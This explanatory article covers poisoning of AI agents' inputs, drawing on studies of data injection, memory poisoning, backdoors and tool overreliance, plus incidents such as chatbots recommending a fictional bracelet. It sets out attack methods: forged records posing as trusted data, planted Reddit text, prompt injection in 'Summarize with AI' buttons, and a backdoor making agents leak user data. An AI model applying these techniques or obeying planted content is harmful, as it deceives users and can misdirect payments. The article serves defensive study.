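# Poisoned inputs to AI agents and confidence in plausible but false data

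## What does it mean to poison an agent's inputs?

Input poisoning means deliberately placing false data where an AI agent will read it while it works. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a task over several steps, with tools such as web search, a code interpreter or a company database. People use agents to manage email, gather information and make purchases. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from material its language model never saw in training, such as today's prices or the contents of a shared folder. Someone who falsifies that material can change what the agent concludes and does without giving it any instructions. The subject belongs partly to computer security and partly to the study of evidence, which has long examined how much a report from an uncertain source should change someone's beliefs.

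### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lays out the steps. The model's entire input at any moment is one stretch of text, called the context. At the start, the context holds only the developer's instructions and a description of each tool. The user's request comes next. The model reads the whole context and produces either a final answer or a call to a tool. If it calls a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result, called the tool return, to the end of the context. The model then reads the longer context, and the loop repeats until it produces a final answer.

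Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its invoices, and a user asks it to settle this week's bills. The agent opens the mailbox, finds an invoice from a regular supplier, compares the amount with the purchase order and looks for the supplier's bank details. In the document folder it finds a letter on the supplier's letterhead with a new account number. The agent now has the letter in its context, along with the invoice and the user's request, and it issues a payment order to the new account. It is still doing what the user wanted, which was to pay the supplier, but the money will reach the supplier only if the account number in the letter is really the supplier's.

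Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, write the loop as an update rule. Let $B_t$ be the agent's picture of the world at step $t$, $O_t$ what its last action returned, and $G$ the user's goal. Lightly simplified, the next intended step $I_{t+1}$ is

$$I_{t+1} = f(B_{t+1}, G), \qquad B_{t+1} = \text{Update}(B_t, O_t)$$

where $f$ stands for the model's reasoning. A false observation $O_t$ enters $B_{t+1}$. Since each later picture builds on the one before, it can affect every step that follows. $G$ stays the same throughout, so a user who looks only at whether the agent is still on task will see nothing wrong.

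False data can also persist after the text that contained it is removed from the context. Context length is limited, so developers compress it. Anthropic describes having the model summarize a long history and continue from the summary, clearing old tool results after use, and letting agents keep notes in files to read later. These are sensible ways to save space, but they can separate a claim from its source. If the invoice agent writes the new account number in its notes and then clears the letter, next month it will find only the note, with no record that the number came from one unverified document.

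### Three kinds of corruption

Writers on AI security use "poisoning" loosely. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a major distinction between attacks on a model's training and attacks on a model already in use. Attacks on a model in use divide further into those that insert hidden instructions and those that only supply false facts.

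Corrupted training data changes the model itself, before any user gives it a task. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes further training small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on records of agents at work, some of which had been poisoned. Poisoning as few as 2% of the records was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when a particular trigger appeared in its input. Without the trigger, the agent behaved normally. An invoice agent with this kind of flaw might pay a thief whenever it read a certain phrase, even if every document it read was true.

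Prompt injection hides instructions in material the agent reads, without changing the model itself. In the invoice case, the letter would contain a line telling the agent to send all payments to another account. This can work because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre adds in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a language model only ever predicts the next token (a small piece of text) and has no inherent distinction between data and instruction. The agency thinks developers may never eliminate this vulnerability completely.

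An attacker can poison an agent's inputs just by supplying false information, such as a wrong account number in a letter, without tampering with the model or hiding instructions in the text. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) illustrates the difference with two versions of a web page selling airline tickets for £100. One version tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, which is an attempt to override its task. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. If that promise were true, an agent looking for the cheapest ticket would be right to buy, so the page is an attack only because the seller is lying.

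Published classifications disagree on where to put poisoned document collections. Vassilev and colleagues class them under prompt injection, although a false document need not contain any instruction. A Google DeepMind classification, summarized in The Decoder's news article *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, separates hidden instructions, slanted content and poisoned document collections. Attackers can put a false fact and a hidden instruction in the same file, but the two are still worth distinguishing because defences against one do not work against the other.

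### Why defences against hidden instructions miss false facts

Developers have several defences against prompt injection. Some run a classifier over incoming text to look for commands. Others train the model to give little weight to orders in tool returns, or split the work between two models so that the one reading outside material cannot steer the one that acts. All of these defences depend on distinguishing instructions from data. The supplier's letter contains only data, so the classifier finds no command, the trained model has no order to disregard, and the split design can pass the account number to the model that acts.

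Choi and colleagues tested a related attack, in which false data is disguised as a trusted record. The disguised data succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that held injected instructions to a success rate of 0.0–0.7%.

Better classifiers would not remove the underlying difficulty, which is that an agent has to believe some of what its tools return. A developer can at least try to give an agent a blanket rule against obeying orders that arrive in a tool return, although *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) points out that users do sometimes want an agent to act on what a message asks. An equivalent rule against believing facts that arrive in a tool return would leave no reason to have tools. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this a "Grounding Paradox" in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*. Developers connect language models to outside sources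 so that the models invent less, but deferring to those sources exposes the models to anyone who can falsify one. Schlichtkrull likewise treats openness to persuasion as something an agent needs, though it is hard to work out which claims the agent should resist.

A defence against false facts has to assess whether a claim is true, and the claim's wording is a poor guide to that. Shi and colleagues note that filters on incoming text work only if malicious intent is visible in the text. In a forged bank letter, it usually isn't. Schlichtkrull proposes fact-checking instead, where the agent looks for outside evidence and examines the source before relying on a claim.

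### Where false data can enter

An attacker needs to reach only one of the places an agent reads from.

- Web pages are the most open route: *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) considers an adversary who publishes false write-ups on public sites where security agents later look for help, and who never touches the model, the search software or the agent.
- Document collections, such as a company wiki or a shared folder, can hold a forged file if outsiders can add to them.
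- Memory carries a false note from one session into later ones, a problem that a co-lead of the relevant entry in a list of top agent risks from OWASP, a software-security organization, describes in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026).
- Tool returns can be wrong at the tool itself, as when a calculator or a database hands back an altered number.
- Other agents can pass on false reports, and since a report is usually a short summary without the source text, the agent that receives it has little to check it against.

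These routes overlap somewhat, because search results and other agents' reports also arrive as tool returns. A false web page may pass through two or three routes before reaching the context. Zhan and colleagues judge the danger highest for agents that choose outside tools by their descriptions or that search collections users can contribute to. They rate it moderate for agents that search the web, and lower for agents confined to a few fixed data services.

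One partial remedy is to rank data by its provenance, the record of where it came from and who handled it. Shi and colleagues rank the system's own instructions and authenticated users highest, a company's internal documents above the open internet, and unverified third parties lowest. That ordering is reasonable, but it ranks channels rather than individual documents, so a forged letter that an employee has saved to the company folder would be trusted as much as any other document there.

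### Falsification and honest error

Plenty of false data has no attacker behind it. Schlichtkrull orders false documents by intent, starting with rumours, which nobody designed to fool people. Next come satire, which is deliberately false but not meant to deceive, and disinformation, which is deliberately false and meant to deceive. Last is "botbait", disinformation made specially for AI agents, such as marketplace listings that warn human buyers away in the hope that an automated buyer will pay. Tools also produce errors. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, point out that some search tools compose answers from several sources, that helper agents write their own reports and that code executors run programs a model wrote. Any of these can return a wrong result that looks fine.

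An agent often cannot tell whether a false statement is outdated or forged, because the words may be identical. A page that names Olaf Scholz as Germany's current chancellor could be an old page that was correct when it was written, or a forgery from yesterday. Telling them apart mostly requires information outside the sentence, such as the page's date, its publisher and what other sources report. An agent with only the page in its context can notice that the claim conflicts with what its model learned in training, but it cannot determine why.

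Whether false data is accidental or deliberate may not matter much for a single answer, since the answer is wrong either way. It matters more for predicting what the false data will look like. An accidental error can take any value and may well look absurd, while a forger chooses a value that serves their purpose and surrounding details that make it believable.

Yang and colleagues' experiments compared plausible corruptions, which are false values that fit the question and its surroundings, with obvious corruptions, which don't fit. If the question is who the German chancellor is, Scholz's name is a plausible corruption and the number 11 is an obvious one. When searching the web, agents running on the 14 models they tested repeated plausible corruptions far more often than obvious ones.

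The invoice letter also has an obvious and a plausible version. In the obvious version, the new account number is three digits short and has a letter in place of a digit, so no bank could route a payment to it, and a simple format check would stop the agent before any money moved. In the plausible version, the number is valid and belongs to a real account. The letterhead matches the supplier's earlier letters, the customer reference is right, and the name at the bottom belongs to someone in the supplier's accounts department. The invoice is genuine and the amount is correct. The only false claim is that the account belongs to the supplier. Suppliers do change banks, and a genuine letter from this supplier could look exactly the same.

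### Measuring confidence and detection

Whether the agent should pay based on that letter depends on how reliable its own confidence is and how well a detector can separate forged documents from genuine ones. Researchers use four measures to assess these.

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and about 80 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 55 are correct, it is overconfident. Calibration differs from accuracy. An agent that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but not very useful.

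Recall is the share of poisoned items that a detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest items that it flags. Suppose a folder holds 1,000 documents, 20 of them poisoned. A detector that flags 15 of the 20 has a recall of 75%. If it also flags 49 of the 980 honest documents, its false alarm rate is 5%. Judging a detector requires both figures, since one that flagged every document would have perfect recall. Even with the fairly good rates in this example, 49 of the detector's 64 flags are on honest documents. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a false alarm rate of 5.7% for a full set of defences, or about 1 in 18 honest retrievals. Most of those false alarms came from harmless text that resembled instructions, such as technical documentation describing system commands.

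Many detectors give each item a score, and someone has to choose a cut-off above which an item counts as suspect. Lowering the cut-off raises both recall and false alarms. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures a detector's performance without requiring a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two poisoned documents score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the poisoned document scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, a classifier called Prompt Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.59 at telling apart pairs of professional emails that differed in a single clause. The emails contained none of the stock phrases, such as "ignore all instructions",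 that such classifiers learn to spot.

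## How does false data reach agents outside the laboratory?

Measuring a detector's recall or AUROC requires knowing which documents are false, and on the live internet usually nobody does. Evidence from working systems is therefore patchier. Some comes from incidents, in which false material reached ordinary users without a researcher arranging it, and some from demonstrations, in which a journalist or researcher deliberately fooled a working product. The success rates come from experiments, in which researchers altered data under controlled conditions and counted the outcomes. Much of this evidence concerns chatbots that search the web before answering, a short version of the agent loop.

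### The public web

In March 2026, Chinese chatbots recommended a fitness tracker called the Apollo-9, which does not exist. China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, had arranged this as a demonstration for its annual consumer-rights gala, which aired on 15 March. According to China Media Project (2026), an industry insider working at CCTV's request used software that anyone could buy on an e-commerce site. Within hours, the insider had invented the product and its specifications and published AI-written reviews under the names of fictional customers. China Daily reports instead that CCTV's own reporters created the product. The software, called Liqing, is used for generative engine optimization (GEO), the business of trying to influence what AI systems retrieve and recommend.

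The investigators then asked two chatbots to recommend a smart health bracelet. Both ranked the Apollo-9 among their top choices, according to TechRepublic's *China Probe*, which draws on the South China Morning Post. The broadcaster did not name the chatbots. China Media Project adds that several platforms were recommending the device three days later.

The false reviews also reached people outside the demonstration. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) describes users who asked a chatbot for a wristband that week and were recommended the Apollo-9, with claimed features including "quantum-entanglement sensors" and "black hole-level battery life". Those specifications are absurd, and language models generally have enough physics in their training to reject them. They probably got through partly because an invented product has no true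 record to contradict the false one. A search for the Apollo-9 would have found little except its own advertising, whereas a search for the German chancellor finds thousands of pages with the right name.

Two successes with unnamed chatbots prove that the method can work, but they are weak evidence of how often it does, because a television programme has little reason to broadcast its failures. The investigation also covered ordinary business, and China Daily reports that companies had already been using GEO to publish promotional articles in bulk for AI systems to retrieve.

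In June 2026, Search Assist, a feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo that writes answers with AI, stated that President Trump had died of rabies on 7 June and that Vice President JD Vance had died of it too. The story began in r/poisonai, a group on the discussion site Reddit whose members post nonsense as fact in the hope that AI systems will repeat it. One of the group's favourite false claims was that Vance had died of rabies. According to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, the group was created in January 2026 and had 45,000 subscribers.

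A site called WKNA News then turned the joke into a news story, in which Vance had bitten the president on the health secretary's advice because rabies would give "superpowers". Gândul's Romanian report *Funcția AI a DuckDuckGo spune utilizatorilor că Trump și Vance au murit* describes WKNA as a site that imitates a local newsroom, runs automated content and takes several stories straight from Reddit. The newsroom styling may have made the story more convincing, and researchers have tested this kind of effect with fake pages of increasing credibility.

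AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's answer cited the WKNA story and an ABC News report. The ABC report was genuine, but it was about a rabies case in Ohio and did not mention Trump or Vance. Anyone who only counted the links would have thought the claim had two sources. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) jokes that a fake site copying a fake post had passed for corroboration.

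The question and the models involved make the failure less surprising. The screenshot that spread online showed an answer to "when did trump die of rabies", which assumes the death. DuckDuckGo also relies on other companies' models, several of them small. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) lists Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5.4 nano among them. A larger model might have been less confident about a presidential death that no major newspaper had reported.

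Gândul reports that the assistant in the Brave browser also repeated the claim. DuckDuckGo admitted that pranksters had tricked its feature, corrected the answer and promised changes. Brave replied that search engines and AI systems are not oracles and that users should check the sources. Checking the sources does not always help, because a human reader can also mistake WKNA for a real newsroom. Tom's Guide called WKNA49 "an official news channel" in its article about the mistake.

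Unlike pranksters, sellers usually don't want the public to notice their false data, so commercial cases tend to surface when somebody goes looking. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a BBC reporter named Germain, who had tricked AI systems into praising his hot-dog eating, recalls a more serious case, in which AI answers about a medical product drew on a fake study that a company had put online. This is one journalist's account, but a reader with a health question would have had little reason to doubt such an answer.

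### Pages that anyone can write on

An attacker who posts on a popular existing page avoids the work of getting a new site into the search results. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how well this works against deep-research agents, which break a question into many searches and write a report with citations. They ran the experiment at Cornell Tech and posted nothing false online.

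The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics, from cancelling a broadband contract to choosing a dating app, to three open research systems called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The systems searched Google as usual, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the reports. The researchers placed their own software between the search engine and the agent. Whenever the agent retrieved a page they had targeted, the software added false text to the end of the returned text. If the agent never retrieved the page, nothing changed, so the test included the difficulty of getting a false claim in front of an agent.

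Between 16.7% and 23.4% of the web addresses the systems retrieved were on sites where the public writes the content. Reddit accounted for more than half of these. The systems also repeatedly retrieved the same pages for different questions on a topic. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one product-comparison video for all 11 questions in its group. An attacker therefore doesn't have to guess how a user will word a question.

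In the main test, the false text was about 13 words long and praised a product, service or business that does not exist. One example recommended Sol Azteca, a fictional Mexican restaurant near Austin. Co-STORM's report then listed Sol Azteca as "highly recommended" among real restaurants and cited the altered Reddit page.

For the attack to succeed, the agent has to retrieve the altered page and then repeat its claim. Let $E$ be the event that the agent receives the altered text and $M$ the event that the final report mentions the fictional product. No report mentioned the product without $E$, so

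$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[E] \times \Pr[M \mid E]$$

For Co-STORM, this is 0.606 × 0.506, or about 0.307. The results for all three systems, with one altered page per topic, were as follows.

| System | Agent retrieved the altered page | Report mentioned the product, when the agent retrieved the page | Report mentioned the product, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
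| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's headline range of 38–51% applies only to runs in which the agent retrieved the altered page. Across all runs, the range was 22–37%. Altering three pages per topic raised the range to 42–62% for runs in which the agent retrieved an altered page and 33–46% for all runs.

In these runs the agents saw only the short extract that a search engine shows under each result, so 13 words made up a large part of each extract. Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents whole Reddit threads with about 130 false words at the end of each. The false text was then at most 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved, but when an agent had retrieved an altered thread, 30–53% of the reports mentioned the fictional product.

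Success depended heavily on the topic. When agents retrieved the altered page, a fictional roadside-assistance firm appeared in 45–100% of reports, depending on the system, while a fictional cryptocurrency appeared in 0–30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect the model handled an unknown coin more cautiously. For weight-loss supplements, no agent retrieved a target page, perhaps because sites like those run by health authorities dominated the results.

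Some design choices favoured the attacker. The researchers picked their targets from logs of what each system had retrieved for these questions, whereas an outsider would have to run searches to estimate what the systems retrieve. They also left out human moderators, who might delete a false comment before a search engine indexed it. But they always put the false text at the end of the page, the worst position for an attacker.

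It is unclear how far the results apply to commercial products. Zhang and colleagues did not test any, because that would have meant publishing false claims on the live web, which they considered unethical. They counted citations instead. User-written pages made up 0.4% of citations by OpenAI's Deep Research (3 of 748) and 12.1% of those by Google's Gemini Deep Research (623 of 5,157). This suggests that Gemini is much more exposed, although an agent can read a page without citing it. Stronger models than GPT-4o-mini may also be less likely to accept a claim from a single forum comment.

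404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports a complaint from the moderators of a biohacking group on Reddit. They say that companies selling peptides and hormone treatments have been covertly posting there so that chatbots will pick up the posts. The moderators could see the posts but not what chatbots did with them, and the article gives no success rate.

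To estimate the possible effect, Zhang and colleagues ran their simulation on 460 questions adapted from Reddit groups on supplements and similar substances. Co-STORM received the false text for 21.5% of the questions, and 10% of its reports mentioned a compound that does not exist. That share was lower than in the main test, largely because the questions were more varied and the agent retrieved the altered pages less often.

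### Memory

Deleting a false web page does not remove a claim that an assistant has already saved to its memory. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant claims in assistants' memories through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

The button delivers an instruction, so this is prompt injection, but its lasting effect is closer to input poisoning. After the click, the assistant's memory holds a statement that a certain company is reliable, and the assistant treats it as the user's own preference. A filter that looks for commands might catch the request on the day of the click, but weeks later it would find only the statement. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who clicks such a button on a blog post, forgets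 about it, and much later asks the assistant for advice on cloud suppliers and commits millions to one of them.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies in links in email traffic. All the companies were real businesses rather than criminal groups. They worked in finance, health, legal services and other fields, and one sold security products. The most aggressive requests placed whole passages of advertising in the assistant's memory.

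Microsoft counted attempts rather than incidents like these. It doesn't say how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the note, and it acknowledges that the requests worked better on some assistants than on others. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The count could also be too low, because it misses any button whose link never appeared in an email. Finding 31 companies seems too little evidence for Microsoft's suggestion that the technique is already widespread, although free tools now make such buttons easy to add to a site.

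A planted memory can also make other false data more persuasive. Many of the sites in Microsoft's sample had comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that remembers a site as authoritative may also trust what strangers post there.

Most assistants let users view and delete stored memories, and Microsoft recommends doing so periodically. This works only if the user can recognize a false entry. "This company is a trusted source" looks odd to someone who never wrote it, but a wrong account number in the invoice agent's notes looks like any other. It would be safer for the assistant to ask the user to confirm a new memory before storing it, while the source document is still at hand.

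### Records and metadata

Agents also read structured data, such as email records and lists of the buttons on a web page. An agent works out what a value in this data means from its position, so it takes the text in the sender field to be the sender's address. It can normally rely on that field because the email service fills it in, but whoever wrote the email controls the whole body. The disguised-data attack that Choi and colleagues studied exploits this difference. The attacker writes an email body that a language model misreads as containing a second email from somebody else, although ordinary mail software would treat it all as a single message.

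They divide an agent's data into a trusted part $D_T$, such as sender fields, and an untrusted part $D_U$, which outsiders can write. Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_A$ the attacker's text, and $\|$ a sign that one text sits inside another. The attack succeeds when

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \,\|\, D_A, D_U))$$

The left side describes the real situation, where the attacker's text is in the untrusted part, and the right side puts the same text in the trusted part. The attacker succeeds if the model's output is nearly the same in both cases. Defences against prompt injection tend to miss the attack because the instructions $I$ are the same on both sides.

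In experiments on six models, the disguise worked 31.3–43.3% of the time on records in JSON, a common data format, and 33.3–100% of the time on web page data. Choi and colleagues also demonstrated attacks on real products. Web agents, including Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, clicked on page elements the attacker had chosen. Coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, ran harmful commands because a stranger's public comment appeared to come from the project's maintainer. In another attack, a forged tool result led an agent to accept a stranger's code without reviewing it. The researchers reported the flaws to the vendors before submitting the paper, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

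These attacks complicate ranking data by provenance, because the record of where data came from can itself be false. A company might allow its invoice agent to accept new bank details only from the supplier's known email address. If a thief's email can contain what looks like a message from that address, the agent may follow the rule and still pay the thief. Choi and colleagues conclude that agents need to separate trusted data from untrusted data, as well as instructions from data. In the invoice case, conventional software could compare the real sender field with the supplier's address before the model reads the message.

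### How often does poisoning succeed, and who would notice?

None of these figures measures how often poisoning succeeds in ordinary use. Microsoft counted requests, Reddit's moderators saw posts, and Zhang and colleagues measured success in a simulation with a small model. Earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite found that outsiders could easily modify 7–30% of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but this measures only the opportunity for poisoning. To estimate the real rate, someone would have to sample the answers people receive, trace each to its sources and check whether those sources are true. AI companies hold the answers and many of the search records, but the checking would still be slow, particularly for claims such as which of two antivirus programs is better.

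The known cases are probably unrepresentative too. The Apollo-9 became public because its inventors announced it on television, and the rabies story because it was ridiculous. A modest false claim about a real product would be much less likely to make the news, and its author has good reason to keep quiet about it.

No one is well placed to see the whole chain. A forum moderator may spot a suspicious post without knowing which agents have read it, while the user sees only the agent's answer and perhaps a link to the page. People who lose money may raise the alarm. For example, a supplier whose bill remains unpaid will complain, and the company can trace the payment back to the forged letter. But someone who bought a slightly worse product on false advice may never find out. People can overlook plausible falsehoods for a long time even on a heavily read site. Zhang and colleagues describe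 a single editor of Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, which nobody exposed for more than a decade.

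## Do agents accept plausible errors more often than obvious ones?

Experiments mostly find that models repeat plausible errors more often than obvious ones, although the size of the gap depends on the tool and on what the model can check for itself. In these experiments, researchers give a model several kinds of false answers and count how often it repeats each kind. The known incidents on the live web are too unrepresentative to answer the question.

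### ClashEval

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and people's names. Each model answered once from memory and again with a document that contained the answer. The researchers altered the answer in the document by multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and changing names slightly, significantly or comically (for example, Bob Green to Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface).

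The models followed a document less often the further its value was from their own answer. In one example, GPT-4o answered from memory that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg, but the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted 30 mg from the genuine document and 45 mg from an altered one, but kept its answer of 20 mg when another altered one said 300 mg.

Models were also less likely to follow the document when they were more confident in the answer they gave from memory. Wu and colleagues measured this confidence by the probability a model gave to the words of that answer. Each rise of 10 percentage points in that probability went with a fall of about 1 to 4.5 points in the chance of following the document, depending on the subject.

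Both tendencies are sensible, but the models often deferred to the document overall. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it still gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time. Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. Deferring helped when only the document was right, and both models then followed it about 90% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also tried comparing the model's answers with and without the document, keeping the one whose probability ranked higher among answers produced the same way. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also raised the rate at which the model kept its own wrong answer despite a correct document, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

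These models are now old, and they read a document placed in the prompt without calling any tools. ClashEval's false values also matched the expected type of answer. Even "Blob Lawnface" is recognizable as a name, so the test could not show what happens when a document contains a number where a name belongs.

### Falsifying three tools

Yang and colleagues (September 2026) compared how agents handle plausible and obvious errors in tool results. They tested 14 models with three tools: web search, a helper agent and a code executor. In each case, they took a correct result and changed only the part relevant to the answer.

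For web search they used 418 questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions labelled by how quickly their answers change. The agent wrote its own queries and received up to five results at a time, which another language model had rewritten to state a false answer chosen in advance. There were three kinds of false answer:

- a plausible value, which was real and had either once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one, such as Scholz in the question about the German chancellor
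- an unrelated value, which was the right answer to a different question in the set, such as 11 for the chancellor
- an invented name, such as Teslan Fengrave, or an extreme number or date, such as 54543 in place of the year 1971.

The rewriting also removed the right answer from the results. Later search results were rewritten the same way, so searching again was unlikely to turn up the right answer.

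The helper agent summarized research papers and nineteenth-century novels in five sentences each, and returned the summaries without the source text. In one condition, the researchers replaced a main claim with a false one. For example, the summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, described a design based on convolution instead of attention. In the other condition, they kept the true claims and added a false one.

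The code executor ran programs for 300 arithmetic problems. If a program's true output was $o$, the agent saw

$$o' = \pm\, o \times r \quad \text{or} \quad o' = \pm\, o \div r, \qquad r = 1 + \frac{p}{100}$$

where $p$ sets the size of the error. It ran from 1 to 100 for small errors and from 101 to 10,000 for large ones. The researchers drew $p$ evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about half of the small errors changed the size of the number by 10% or less, while a typical large error made it about 11 times too big or too small. Half of the errors of each size also reversed the sign.

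The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer repeated the false content. The override rate covers only questions that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The results below are averages over the 14 models.

| Tool | What the agent received | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible value | 68.0% | 56.4% |
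| Web search | Unrelated value | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Web search | Invented name or extreme number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Helper agent | Main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Helper agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Small error | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor | Large error | 24.5% | 22.7% |

### What makes an error obvious

In search, agents adopted plausible values more than five times as often as unrelated ones, which were real answers borrowed from other questions. Invented and extreme values came in between, and this order held for all 14 models. Invented values were probably more convincing than unrelated ones because they still fit the type of answer the question calls for. When a question asks who holds a German political office, a model can reject the number 11 without knowing anything about German politics, but it can't easily tell whether an unfamiliar name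 like Teslan Fengrave belongs to a new officeholder or is made up.

The 36.9% figure also combines invented names with extreme numbers and dates. The researchers built the names from syllables that follow real naming conventions and had a language model check that they were plausible in context, but did nothing to make the extreme numbers and dates plausible. Some of the unrelated values probably fitted by accident, since a number borrowed from one question can look reasonable as the answer to another. The three conditions therefore do not form a scale from mild to extreme, unlike ClashEval's multipliers.

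A drop in an agent's accuracy is also different from how often it repeats a specific falsehood. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, found that unrelated evidence lowered accuracy more than plausible evidence did, but they did not measure how often a specific falsehood was repeated.

The gap was smaller for the other two tools. With the helper agent, this may have little to do with plausibility. An agent condensing a summary can leave out an added claim to save space, but it can hardly leave out the main point.

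Yang and colleagues found that in arithmetic, agents adopted 56.3% of small errors that kept the right sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it. An agent can often check the sign without doing the calculation. For example, a positive number raised to any power is positive. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, never adopted a small error with a reversed sign. But it adopted false numbers in 48.0% of the exponentiation runs, where about half of the errors kept the right sign, so it must have accepted nearly all of those.

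The type of calculation had a similar effect. Agents adopted small errors in 13.0% of additions but 57.1% of logarithms, which are much harder to estimate. An error is obvious only if the agent has an easy way to check it, so even a large error in a logarithm may go unnoticed.

### When the agent already knew the answer

Adopting a false value is sometimes reasonable, as when an agent that doesn't know who won last week's match believes a search result. Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted false values more often for facts that change quickly (76.6%) than for facts that never change (59.7%), as one would hope. The override rate is a better measure of excessive trust, although an agent may still be right to doubt its memory of something that could have changed.

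The clearest failures are on facts that never change, where the override rate for plausible values was still 53.9%. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading falsified search results, several answered Albert II, a monkey that reached space in 1949 but never orbited.

Arithmetic doesn't change, but some models that were good at it still accepted a code executor's wrong answers. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 93.6% of the problems on its own. When the executor's answer to one of those problems was slightly wrong, the model repeated it 60.2% of the time.

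The problem persisted in longer tasks. Yang and colleagues gave six models 54 problems that required looking up a literary fact and then using it in a calculation. Agents got more than 98% right when both tools returned correct results. When both returned plausible errors, accuracy fell to 26.2% if a helper agent supplied the fact and 19.8% if a web search did. On word problems that used only the code executor, the override rate was lower, at 21.4%.

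The paper's highest override rate, 91.9%, needs more caution. It comes from multiple-choice questions about long texts, which the agent knew only through a helper agent's report. With four options, a model guessing at random would get at least two out of three attempts right about 16% of the time, so some of the answers that the false report "overrode" were probably lucky guesses.

### Larger and newer models

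Larger models usually resisted errors better than smaller ones from the same family. In Yang and colleagues' search test, Qwen3-30B adopted 81.9% of plausible false values and Qwen3-235B adopted 75.7%. The rates were 18 to 19 percentage points lower for the versions of these models that reason at length before answering. However, GPT-OSS-120B adopted slightly more small arithmetic errors than GPT-OSS-20B, a model about one-sixth its size.

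In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) found the reverse trend among much smaller models. They gave agents a separate neural network that predicted the category of a document in a linked collection. Agreement with its predictions rose from 60% for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 98% for one with 7 billion. These agents had largely stopped adding their own judgement, although agreeing with a tool is not necessarily a mistake. The two results are compatible if a model has to become good at using tools before it can become good at doubting them, though neither study tests that directly.

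Yang and colleagues ran the plausible search condition on four more models, using 90 of the questions, to see whether stronger models had the same weakness.

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

All four were below the 14-model averages of 68.0% and 56.4%. The comparison is rough because each of the four attempted each question only once with the tool and once without it. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%, so we can't rank these models against each other from the table. Still, the results make it unlikely that any of them had solved the problem.

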